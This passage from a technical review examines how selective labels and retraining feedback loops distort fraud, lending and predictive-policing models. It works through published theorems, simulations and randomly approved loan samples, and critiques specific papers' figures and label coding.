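The researchers compared this with a lottery in which a claim's chance of investigation is proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. The selected claims then varied around (0.5, 0.5), and both estimates converged on the true values. Claims with different mixtures of x₁ and x₂ in effect provide different equations for the two unknown weights.

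One might blame the failure on the insurer's updating, since it treats the claims it picked as if they were a random sample. Revelas and colleagues prove that the updating is correct. The probability of picking a claim with characteristics x and then reaching verdict y is

P(x | past data) × P(y | x, θ)

The first factor doesn't depend on the true weights once the past data are known, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The insurer can therefore use the ordinary formula however it selects claims, provided investigators don't also act on unrecorded suspicions. But the formula can't supply information that is missing from the selected claims.

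Revelas and colleagues also propose a condition for selection to be *consistent*, meaning that the estimates converge on the truth. Each investigated claim is represented by a column of its characteristics, and multiplying that column by its transpose gives a matrix. The condition is that the average of these matrices over all investigations approaches a fixed matrix that has an inverse. If every claim is (1, 1), the average is a matrix of four ones, which has no inverse. They conjecture that the condition is sufficient but have not proved it. They also have not proved that their lottery is consistent, so the evidence for it is the simulations.

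The simulated insurer is also unusual because even its least suspicious claims have a 50% chance of fraud. The lottery is therefore at most about twice as likely to pick the most suspicious claim as the least suspicious one, which is close to choosing at random. If the model gave some claims a 40% chance of fraud and others 0.1%, the same lottery would be 400 times as likely to pick a claim of the first kind as one of the second, and the model would take much longer to learn about the second kind. The simulation also assumes that a (1, 1) claim is always available, whereas an insurer that investigates 200 claims a month has to take a variety of them.

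The wrong weights don't harm this insurer's decisions while (1, 1) claims keep arriving, because those are the claims most likely to be fraudulent. But when it has to choose among other claims, it would investigate a (0.5, 0) claim before a (0, 1) claim, although the true chance of fraud is 62% for the first and 73% for the second.

In another simulation, Revelas and colleagues compared their lottery with Thompson sampling, a common method of exploration. They divided claims into 50 groups. Thompson sampling draws a plausible fraud rate for each group based on the insurer's current beliefs, and the insurer investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. After 1,000 investigations, the insurer had learned the high fraud rates well but the low ones poorly, because it rarely chose groups that seemed safe. The lottery estimated both high and low rates better, helped by a formula that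 linked all the claims and had the correct form. An insurer with the wrong formula would lose that advantage.

### When the population responds to the model

The claims in that model stay the same whatever the insurer does, but loan applicants and fraudsters often react to how decisions are made. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose deployment changes the population they predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends it to lenders with selective labels.

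Selective labels are one of several ways in which a decision can affect later models. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this the "ML model feedback loop", because decisions alter the training data. In their other four types, decisions change who applies, what people are really like, what the records show about them, or how their cases turn out. A lender can have several of these loops at once, since refusals leave gaps in its training data, repaid loans raise borrowers' credit scores, and a high interest rate makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can reduce, preserve or increase bias.

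In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a population D(θ). The lender retrains on that population, deploys the new model, and repeats. A model is *stable* if retraining on the population it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

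εβ/γ

Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't apply. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, since another model might perform better on the population it would itself produce.

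This theorem assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues give a small example in which the lender does not, and the guarantee fails. In the example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and all of them repay. The lender predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)) and accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0. It can set θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum B.

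If the lender saw every outcome, its average loss would be

0.9 × ln(1 + exp(θ)) + 0.1 × ln(1 + exp(−θ))

Raising θ improves the predictions for 10% of applicants and worsens them for 90%, so the best permitted value is 0. The lender would then predict a 50% chance of repayment for every applicant and accept them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0 and retrains only on accepted applicants. It accepts only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay, so it never sees a default. Its measured loss is ln(1 + exp(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so it chooses the largest permitted value, B. In the next round it accepts the same type of applicant and chooses B again. If B is 5, the lender gives the majority a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. Its model is then as far from the correct one as the permitted range allows.

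The population never changes in this example, so selective labels cause the whole failure. The example is contrived. The model has no constant term, so it can't represent the fact that everybody repays. The ban on negative values also matters, because with full data and no ban the lender would set θ to about −2.2. A lender that started at exactly 0 would accept everyone and stay there. The counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real lenders would have this problem.

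### Preparing for the worst among refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the recorded data on refused applicants without guessing their outcomes. Suppose a refused applicant's chance of repaying lies between l and u. A model's expected loss on that applicant is linear in that chance, so the worst case is at either l or u. The lender trains the model on a smoothed version of this worst-case loss for refused applicants and on the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

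If the lender knows nothing about a refused applicant's chance of repaying, l is 0 and u is 1. The lender can narrow this range by assuming that the chance changes by at most L for each unit of difference between two applicants' recorded facts. If accepted applicants of some kind repay 60% of the time and L is 0.15, a refused applicant one unit away has a chance of repaying between 45% and 75%. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the lender's model then ends up within a certain distance of the stable one, but they don't prove that it ever stops changing. The distance grows with the share of applicants refused and the width of their ranges.

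They tested the method on a simulated lending market built from American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. After each round, scores rose for applicants with more than a 50% chance of repaying and fell for the rest, by amounts that depended on the model's predictions. The average width of the range for refused applicants shrank to about 0.08. The final model was 0.212 from the stable model of a lender that saw every outcome, closer than any competing method. Training on accepted applicants alone produced a model that was farther away. Pooling the accepted applicants from three rounds made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem was the source of the data rather than the amount.

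Those results assume that the lender knows L. The lender can't learn it from accepted applicants alone, because the chance of repaying might change more abruptly on the other side of the threshold. When the researchers estimated L from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15, and the distance rose to 0.363. The method still beat the others, and the average loss rose by only 0.001. It therefore works with a poor estimate of L, at least in this market, but a lender without expert knowledge would need to approve some applicants at random to estimate L at all.

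The distances also overstate how much the models differ in performance, since two sets of weights can differ a good deal and still make similar predictions. In versions of the market that responded more strongly to the model, a method by Chang and Wiens matched the loss of the lender with full information, even though its model was farther from the stable one.

### Patrols and coloured balls

Predictive policing systems use past crime data to decide where to send officers, who then find crime mostly where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another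 ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Take two neighbourhoods with identical crime rates and one ball each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every patrol finds a crime. Here is one possible start:

| Day | Red balls | Black balls | Chance of patrolling A | Officer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | – |

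The chance of three visits to A in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, compared with 1/8 if the officer tossed a coin each morning. Luck in the first few days has a lasting effect, and A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One time in five, one of these identical neighbourhoods ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If patrols find crime only some of the time, the process is slower but leads to the same range of results.

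When the urn starts with more balls, A's share of patrols depends less on luck and more on the old records. If the urn began with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A's share of patrols would stay close to 62% indefinitely, even though the two neighbourhoods had the same amount of crime.

If the crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each neighbourhood's share of crime, which would give B about 52% of them, but they prove that B's share approaches 100%. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, B gets 11 of every 21 new balls on average. That raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of new balls again.

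This result describes the very long run. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. From an equal start, the number of red balls would have to grow ten-billion-fold before black balls outnumbered them ten to one. Over any period that matters to a police force, the old records and early luck would affect the outcome far more than a difference of one percentage point.

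Runaway feedback is faster when the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed every day, which kept the urn small and gave each new ball more influence. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first neighbourhood, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there approached 100%.

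Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated policing with PredPol, a commercial system used by police in Los Angeles and elsewhere. PredPol treats each crime as making further crimes nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. As Ensign and colleagues describe the study, Lum and Isaac combined Oakland's police records with an artificial population of likely drug users, based on public health surveys. When they updated the data with crimes that simulated patrols discovered, PredPol repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. The study used PredPol's real method but simulated the patrols and their discoveries.

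Crimes that residents report are a kind of outside label, since the reports arrive regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. If reports and discoveries count equally, their equation gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, compared with 100% without reports and a correct share of 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but drug use often has no victim to report it.

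Their correction is to discard some of the discoveries. Suppose that officers visit A on 900 days and B on 100, and find crime on 10% of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the police discard 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B, they keep 9 from each, which reflects the equal crime rates. In general, a find from one neighbourhood goes into the data with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols:

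Chance of adding a red ball = (A's share) × (A's crime rate) × (B's share)

Chance of adding a black ball = (B's share) × (B's crime rate) × (A's share)

The shares are the same in both lines, so the balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. The filter has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, but it discards 82 of the 100 finds in this example. In the simulations, patrols in the corrected urn approached the right shares. When PredPol's data was filtered the same way, its patrols fluctuated widely around those shares.

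The correction still needs overlap, meaning that each neighbourhood must have some chance of being patrolled. If the police always patrolled the neighbourhood with the higher prediction, the filter would discard everything they found there, and they would find nothing in the other.

### Mistakes in apple tasting

The urn model contains only counts, with no features to learn from. In research on apple tasting, the learner classifies cases by their features and sees labels only for those it flags. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study how many mistakes the best possible learner must make over T cases if an adversary chooses the cases. They first assume that some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly.

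Suppose there are infinitely many types of claim and exactly one is fraudulent. An insurer that learned the truth about every claim could treat them all as honest until the fraudulent type appeared, and would make one mistake. If it sees labels only for flagged claims, this approach never identifies the fraudulent type, so the insurer misses it every time. To find it, the insurer has to flag some claims it expects to be honest. The lowest number of mistakes it can achieve then grows in proportion to the square root of T, the number of claims, so with a hundred times as many claims it makes about ten times as many mistakes.

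If instead every type but one is fraudulent, the insurer can flag everything. The first false alarm reveals the honest type, so one mistake is again enough. The two problems are equally hard with full labels, but their difficulty differs greatly when labels are one-sided. Raman and colleagues prove that with one-sided labels, the number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows with the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. The square-root pattern doesn't occur with full labels.

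Helmbold and colleagues had already found a way to turn an ordinary learner into an apple taster. If the ordinary learner makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses over T cases with full labels, the apple taster makes on average at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes. With M₋ = 1 and T = 10,000, the second term is 200. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes one of their algorithms, which tastes an apple it expects to be bad with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After 3 mistakes and 100 tasted apples, the probability is 20%. If it makes no more mistakes, the probability falls to 2% after 10,000 tasted apples.

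These results make learning from one-sided feedback look more feasible than the loops above do. Raman and colleagues also allow for noisy labels, and show that the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule needs to grow only slightly faster than the square root of T. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), a learner can succeed without randomness whenever learning is possible with full labels.

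In the apple-tasting model, a learner can flag any number of cases, but a fraud team can review only as many as its hours allow. A method designed to guard against the worst possible sequence of cases can also perform poorly on an ordinary one. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's study of spam filters, in which Helmbold's approach did worse than a simple strategy that never explored.

### When a loop corrects itself

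A *greedy* learner always acts on its current best estimate and never tries something else to gain information. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, establish when such a learner corrects itself. Their answer depends on what they call a decoy, a false account of the world that makes inferior choices look best and matches the truth about everything the learner sees while acting on it.

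The insurer's belief that B claims are honest is a decoy, meaning that it correctly predicts the verdicts on A claims, the only ones the insurer reviews, and that reviewing only A claims would be the right policy if it were true. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if no decoy fits the learner's assumptions, a greedy learner's average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero. If a decoy does fit them, then with some starting data the learner has a chance of following it forever.

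The weights in the first model of this section are wrong, but they still lead the insurer to the likeliest frauds, so they are not a decoy. A loop can therefore settle on a wrong model that still produces the right policy. That may be acceptable to an organisation that only wants to catch fraud. The wrong weights matter more if the organisation also uses the model to set prices, explain refusals or estimate how much fraud it misses.

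Knowing how the unselected cases relate to the selected ones can rule out decoys. If the police knew that the crime rates in the two neighbourhoods added up to 21%, and patrols in A found crime 10% of the time, they could infer a rate of 11% in B without patrolling it. A formula that applies to all cases can also rule out decoys, if the selected cases vary enough to determine its weights.

In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove that a greedy learner choosing between two actions does about as well as one that explores, provided the cases meet a condition they call covariate diversity. The condition is that, whatever the learner's current weights, the cases it would assign to each action vary in every direction. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy learner beat a wide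 range of exploring learners on more than 400.

That is good evidence that exploration is often unnecessary, but fraud teams are unlikely to benefit. Covariate diversity must hold for every possible set of weights. If a model has a constant term, as most do, some weights lead it to select no cases, and the condition fails. A team that reviews 2% of claims is close to selecting none. When the condition is in doubt, Bastani and colleagues suggest starting greedily, testing whether the selected cases are varied enough, and exploring only if they are not.

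The type of model also matters. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learners can succeed when the model is a linear formula and the cases are varied. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes, the labelled cases provide little information about dissimilar ones, so decoys exist for almost every version of the truth.

Even with a correct formula and a random initial sample, a lender may never correct a mistaken estimate. Jiang and colleagues prove this with a small subgroup, a tenth of applicants, that shares no features with the rest, so the lender can learn about the group only from its own members' loans. Suppose these loans earn on average 0.1 more than the lender's cut-off, with a standard deviation of 1, and the initial sample includes 25 of them. The standard error of the group's average is then 0.2, and the estimate has a 31% chance of falling below the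 cut-off. If it does, the lender refuses the whole group and never gets another result to correct the estimate.

The groups most likely to be wrongly shut out are those whose exclusion costs the lender least. If loans to a group earned 0.6 more than the cut-off, the chance of wrongly shutting it out after the same sample would be about 0.1%. But the people refused may lose a lot even if the lender loses little. Jiang and colleagues propose adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, so that the lender keeps accepting people from a group until it has enough evidence to refuse them.

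### What the proofs leave open

Most of these theorems prove that a loop can fail but don't establish how often it does. The chance of getting stuck on a decoy is above zero, but Slivkins and colleagues point out that it may be very small. Some results also describe a limit that no organisation would exist long enough to reach, as with the crime rates of 10% and 11%.

The proofs that a loop succeeds depend on assumptions that are hard to check with the data the loop produces. They generally require that the learner's formula can represent the true pattern, or they measure success only against the best rule the formula allows. Many also require the pattern to stay fixed. Fraudsters who move towards whatever goes unpunished would break that assumption, and could cause losses through a gap in the data that was previously harmless. Change can also help, because reviewers will come across a new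 kind of fraud by accident if it drifts towards claims that the model already flags.

These models also omit reviewers who make the same mistake every time. Some allow random noise in the labels, which averages out over many cases, but the errors of a reviewer who consistently clears well-hidden frauds do not. A lottery that sent more of those frauds to that reviewer would produce more wrong labels.

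## Simulations of retraining on loan and fraud records

Proofs about retraining loops describe hypothetical populations. Researchers can study how a loop behaves with real borrowers or real fraud by replaying old records. They take a file that contains the outcome of every case and hide many of the outcomes from a simulated organisation. The organisation trains a model on a first batch, uses it to decide on the next batch, and sees only the outcomes that those decisions would have revealed. It adds the new cases to its data, retrains and repeats. The researchers also train an *oracle*, a model that gets every outcome in every batch. If they score both models on the same cases, any difference in the scores comes from the missing labels.

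### A bank that keeps retraining

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, replayed three sets of consumer credit records. They discarded many repaid loans from two of the sets to raise the share of defaults.

| Source of records | Records used | Share repaid | First batch, random forest | First batch, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
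| Credit card customers in Taiwan | 30,000 | 78% | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| PaiPaiDai, a Chinese lending platform | 31,389 | 77% | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| LendingClub, loans from 2017 | 121,974 | 50% | 60,000 | 60,000 |

They tried eight kinds of model and chose random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which did well on all three datasets. Both combine the predictions of many decision trees.

The simulated bank starts with a random batch from the file. To choose its size, Scarone and Baeza-Yates trained models on larger and larger samples until accuracy levelled off. In each later round, the bank draws new applicants at random from the rest of the file, and its set of customers becomes

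C(i) = C(i − 1) ∪ {p in the new sample : M(i − 1, p) = 1}

Here C(i) is the set of customers after round i, and M(i − 1, p) is the previous model's prediction for applicant p. The bank keeps its earlier customers, adds the applicants with a prediction of 1, and trains the next model on the enlarged set. The oracle is trained on everyone in the sample.

The oracle's figures hardly changed from round to round. The retrained models' accuracy fell for every combination of dataset and decision threshold except LendingClub at the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. But their recall rose well above the oracle's, and their precision stayed level or rose slightly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates argue that an outside observer would conclude that the system was improving and attribute the lower accuracy to something else, such as a change in the market.

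### Where the rising recall comes from

The pattern in these percentages arises because true negatives and false negatives grew over the rounds for the oracle but stayed constant for the retrained models. This means that Scarone and Baeza-Yates scored each retrained model on the bank's own accumulated customers. People with a prediction of 0 appear among those customers only in the first batch, because the rule keeps them out of every later one. If true positives accumulate and false negatives don't, recall goes up even if the model's predictions haven't improved.

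A worked example, with numbers that approximate the random forest's results on the Taiwan data, shows how large this effect can be. Out of 1,000 applicants, 221 default. The model predicts default for 120 applicants, of whom 78 do default, and it misses the other 143 defaulters. The example assumes that the model never changes and that five more batches of 1,000 applicants follow. The table counts default as the positive class, so recall is the share of defaulters that the model identifies.

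| Cases used for scoring | Number | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6,000 | 81.5% | 65% | 35% |
| First batch, then only predicted defaulters | 1,600 | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| First batch, then only predicted repayers | 5,400 | 83% | 65% | 8% |

The row for predicted defaulters matches what Scarone and Baeza-Yates found. Accuracy fell, precision stayed level and recall rose sharply. The match is odd because a bank would lend to the people it expects to repay, as the bank described in their paper does. Like *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021), their paper treats repayment as the positive class, so a false negative is a good applicant whom the bank refuses.

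The published figures, however, fit only the opposite coding, in which 1 means default. On the Taiwan data, the random forest had a recall of 35% and an accuracy of 81%. Repayers make up 78% of those records. If they were the positive class, missing 65% of them would misclassify about 51% of all records, so accuracy could not exceed about 49%.

The fall in accuracy also suggests that the simulation added predicted defaulters. As the bank adds customers, its overall accuracy moves towards the model's accuracy on the kind of people it adds. For predicted defaulters, that is the model's precision, which was 65% on the Taiwan data and 56% on PaiPaiDai, well below its accuracy on all applicants. LendingClub was the one dataset where accuracy did not fall, as expected, since precision there was 98% and accuracy 97%. In the Taiwan example, adding predicted repayers would have raised the bank's accuracy.

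Unless the paper leaves out a step that switched the labels, the simulation is therefore closer to a fraud team, which gets labels for the cases it flags, than to a bank. The result is still useful, because an insurer whose records combine one old random audit with years of flagged claims would see its calculated recall rise every year, even if it had stopped improving its model.

The coding also affects the paper's other main finding. Scarone and Baeza-Yates define a model's social cost as c × (false negatives) + (false positives) and look for the threshold that minimises it. They intend a high c to protect good applicants from refusal. At c = 5, the random forest's accuracy on LendingClub fell by less than 1.3% relative to its best value, which they take as encouragement to use such thresholds. On the Taiwan data, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.1%. A bank that approved everyone would be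 correct for 78% of the Taiwan customers, so a rule that leaned towards approval should not do worse than that. The lower accuracy makes sense if a high c penalises missed defaults, in which case the "socially optimal" bank refuses more people.

The simulation doesn't show that the models get worse as survival bias builds up, as Scarone and Baeza-Yates conclude, because it scores the retrained models and the oracle on different people. Survival bias is their term for the effect of selection on the data. The results do show that an organisation's own figures can change dramatically for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model. A large real decline is also unlikely because the bank starts with a random sample of between a fifth and a half of the whole file, which is big enough that more data of the same kind would barely improve its accuracy.

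### Accuracy up, recall down

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, again used data from the same three sources, this time to test reject inference methods. Here accuracy was the misleading figure, because it improved as the lender retrained while recall collapsed. They link recall to "rejection quality", the ability to screen out defaulters, so default appears to be the positive class here and the lender adds the people it expects to repay to its training data.

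The table's row for predicted repayers shows this pattern. Accuracy rises from 81.5% to 83% and recall falls from 35% to 8%, even though the model again never changes. The lender refuses loans to the defaulters the model catches, so its records include such defaulters only from the first batch. The defaulters the model misses get loans and accumulate in the records.

The two papers can therefore report different results for recall while describing the same feedback loop. Recall calculated on an organisation's own data tends to rise if the cases predicted positive are the ones that enter the data, and to fall if they are the ones left out. Accuracy rises if the model is right more often about the people who enter the data than about applicants in general, and falls if it is right less often. A manager who knows which cases enter the records can predict which figures will drift.

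This arithmetic reproduces the 2026 pattern, but it leaves out reject inference, which could also make the models themselves worse. A wrong guess about a refused applicant goes into the training data as if it were a real outcome, and the next model may repeat it. Only a test on a sample that includes refused applicants, with their real outcomes, can show whether the model got worse or the results changed because different people were counted.

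Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose that the lender obtain such a sample by deliberately approving some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. In their experiments, approving 2–5% of them was enough to reveal how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that accuracy was highest without this exploration, although rejection quality improved with it.

The Taiwan example helps explain both results. Over five batches, the lender refuses 600 people. If it approves a random 5% of them, or 30 people, about 20 will default. Adding these 30 loans to its records lowers its accuracy slightly, because the model is right less often about predicted defaulters than about predicted repayers. Recall rises from 8% to about 10%, but a lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would stop approving applicants at random.

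But if the lender uses inverse-probability weights, each of the 30 counts 20 times. The defaulters among them represent about 390 defaulters, and the lender's estimate of recall returns to 35%. With only 30 people, the estimate will vary by a few percentage points, but the lender can easily tell 35% from 8%. The extra defaults are also few compared with the 715 it incurs over the same five batches by approving people its model wrongly classifies as safe. Whether the cost is close to zero depends on the size of the loans, since a lender may lose far more on one default than it earns on one repaid loan.

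Thirty cases are enough to check a figure, but they add little to a training set of 5,400. A lender exploring at a 5% rate might therefore discover the problem and still need many more exploratory loans, or many more years, to correct its model for the kinds of applicant it usually refuses.

### Blocked applications counted as fraud

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) offers better evidence that a model can become worse in use, because it scores each model on the true labels of a later month. The data, from a large bank, cover more than 500,000 online account applications over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. As with blocked payments, nobody finds out which blocked applications were fraudulent. Pombal and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, report that firms commonly reuse blocked applications as examples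 of fraud when they train the next model. Tax and colleagues warned against this practice.

The first model in the simulation trains on three months of correctly labelled data. The researchers use a fourth month, the validation set, to choose the best of 50 versions and to set a threshold that blocks 5% of honest applicants. Banks usually set such a limit because wrongly blocked applicants may take their business elsewhere. The researchers test the model on the fifth month, then shift every period forward by a month and repeat the process until they have trained four models. From the second model onwards, the data include labels that earlier models produced. Every blocked application is labelled as fraud, and so is every fraud that got through, because those frauds come to light later.

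Because fraud is rare, most of the blocked applicants are honest. In a month with 100,000 applications, 1,000 are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. At a 5% false-positive rate, the bank blocks 4,950 honest applicants. If it also blocks half of the frauds, 91% of the applicants it blocks are honest. Once the 500 missed frauds are discovered, the records contain 5,950 fraud labels, 83% of which are wrong.

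These labels also distort the measured false-positive rate. If the next model learns to flag everyone who resembles the 4,950 honest people that the first model blocked, those flags look like correct detections in a month labelled by the first model. The team then sets the threshold so that the new model blocks 5% of the people still labelled honest, or about 4,700 more people. The measured false-positive rate is 5%, but the true rate is nearly 10%. If the same thing happens twice more, the true rate passes 18% while the measured rate stays at 5%.

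This calculation is simplified, but the results in Pombal and colleagues are similar. The true false-positive rate roughly tripled between the first model and the fourth, while the team would have believed it was at its 5% limit. The rate rose from 8% to 30% for older applicants and ended at 15% for younger ones. (The paper also prints 15% as the starting rate for younger applicants, apparently by mistake, since its text describes a threefold rise.) The gap between the age groups therefore widened too, and the bank would not have seen this in its own figures either.

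The researchers then tried a common fairness correction, setting a separate threshold for each age group so that both groups had the same false-positive rate on the validation set. The two groups' true rates still tended to move apart as wrong labels accumulated, because the correction equalised measured rates that were wrong. Discarding older training data, as many firms do to save storage and computing, seemed to reduce the gap between measured and true rates but increased the disparity between the groups.

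Some of the damage comes from the threshold. If a later model still ranks applicants fairly well, a bank that knew the true rate could undo that part by raising its threshold to block fewer people. Pombal and colleagues report only false-positive rates for this experiment, so it isn't clear how much the ranking deteriorated or how much more fraud the later models caught.

### Better guesses about blocked payments

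Counting every blocked case as fraud is a crude way to fill in missing outcomes, and other replays suggest that more careful estimates can work well. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that chooses which kinds of blocked payment to release. It used cases at one risk level as a substitute for the unknown outcomes of blocked payments at the next level up. Compared with a fixed fraud model, the system raised recall by 12.3 percentage points with these substitute labels and by 15.0 points with the true ones. It released the same general type of payment with both sets of labels, but somewhat more with the substitutes.

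That is a good result for an inexpensive method, and it fits the idea that extrapolation is most reliable just past the threshold. The paper cautions that the substitutes may still be wrong for any particular blocked payment. Only a narrow group of payments was eligible for release, which also limited the harm from a bad guess.

*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on all kinds of payments that an online shop's older system blocked, using newer fraud models' scores to estimate how risky each payment was. Over four later months, this raised precision weighted by payment value by an average of 3.36 points compared with training on approved payments alone. But the newer models may lack the information that led the older system to block a payment. Their scores can then pass on the older system's mistakes, so the paper advises against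 treating them as true labels. In Pombal's experiment, false labels of this kind accumulated even though each model met its target on the validation set.

### Selected records and fixed behaviour

The main strength of replayed records is that the hidden outcomes are real. Researchers don't have to assume how risk depends on income or how fraud differs from honest business, as they do with an invented population. They can also repeat a simulation under different rules and compare each result with the truth, which no working bank can do.

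But the recorded outcomes usually come from cases that an earlier decision had already selected. In the data that Mansouri assembled, for example, LendingClub issued loans to only about 14% of 2012 applicants. A simulation that refuses some of these borrowers hides outcomes for the least promising of them, but even they had passed LendingClub's checks. The people a real lender refuses are likely to differ much more from its customers, so the simulation may understate the problem.

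Researchers can't easily repair this by adding the records of rejected applicants. Those records have no outcomes, and they don't measure quite the same things. Mansouri notes that LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for an issued loan, while the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the applicant requested. A model could learn to tell the two groups apart by such differences, which are unrelated to applicants' ability to repay.

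The same records can also make default look easier to predict than it is. Both models in the 2025 loan simulation were right about 97% of the time on LendingClub and roughly 80% of the time on the other two datasets. LendingClub's public file includes repayment details that don't exist when someone applies, which is why Mansouri removed them. Scarone and Baeza-Yates kept the fields most strongly correlated with default, which may have included some of these details. If so, we can learn little from their LendingClub results about a lender that has only an application form.

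Pombal and colleagues' simulation may have a similar problem, because their bank was already using a fraud model when it collected the data. They write that a bank never learns whether the applications it blocks were fraudulent, but they don't explain how any applications that the earlier model blocked got the labels that the simulation treats as true.

People in replayed records can't respond to a new model. A refused borrower doesn't go elsewhere and build up a credit history, and a fraudster whose method works doesn't use it again. Pombal and colleagues tested one form of change in a separate experiment. They gave 50 models two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group of applicants, then made both features useless in the test period, as though fraudsters had learned to avoid them. The models that would have been best without this change were no longer the best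 or the fairest, because they had relied on the two features and neglected useful patterns elsewhere in the data. But the researchers set this change in advance, so the simulated fraudsters adapted in the same way whatever each model blocked.

None of these replays includes a reviewer who can be wrong, either. A loan record shows whether the borrower repaid, so the simulated bank always learns the true outcome for the people it accepts. Many of the fraud labels in Pombal's simulation are false, but those errors come from the model's own blocks, not from investigators. A team that retrains on human verdicts could have errors from both sources in its data.

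## Credit studies with randomly approved applicants

The simulated banks drew their customers from files of people a real lender had already accepted. But a few lenders have approved some applicants without scoring them, then waited to see who repaid.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used such a sample from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. The data cover 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Monedo's scoring model accepted 39,579 of them and refused 18,047, and Monedo gave loans to the other 1,967 applicants without scoring them. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Of the loans to accepted applicants, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those to unscored applicants.

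A sample of randomly approved applicants is the strongest check on any correction for selective labels. It includes real outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse, so researchers don't have to assume how those people would have behaved. However, it only describes people who apply to that lender.

Lenders rarely approve applicants at random because it is expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 unscored loans went bad, about 530 more than Monedo would have expected from the same number of ordinary loans. Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier experiments on reject inference and mark only seven as having a representative test sample. Four of those seven used the same data, from a British lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) reports that the lender absorbed the losses to get a database that needed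 no reject inference.

The random sample's bad rate of 66% is too high to fit the acceptance rate in Monedo's file. The model accepted 69% of the scored applications in the file. If 39% of those loans were bad, the overall bad rate could not exceed 58%, even if every refused applicant had defaulted. The file probably leaves out many refusals, because Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20–40%. The random sample may also come from a period with riskier applicants. At an acceptance rate of 30%, bad rates of 39% among accepted applicants and 66% overall would imply that about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

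### How the methods fill in missing outcomes

Suppose 500 applicants have about the same score. The lender accepted 200 of them, and 20 of those defaulted. It refused the other 300 and now wants to use their records to train a new model.

The crudest method labels every refused applicant as having defaulted. This raises the default rate for this score in the training data from 10% to 64%, because 320 of the 500 records now count as defaults.

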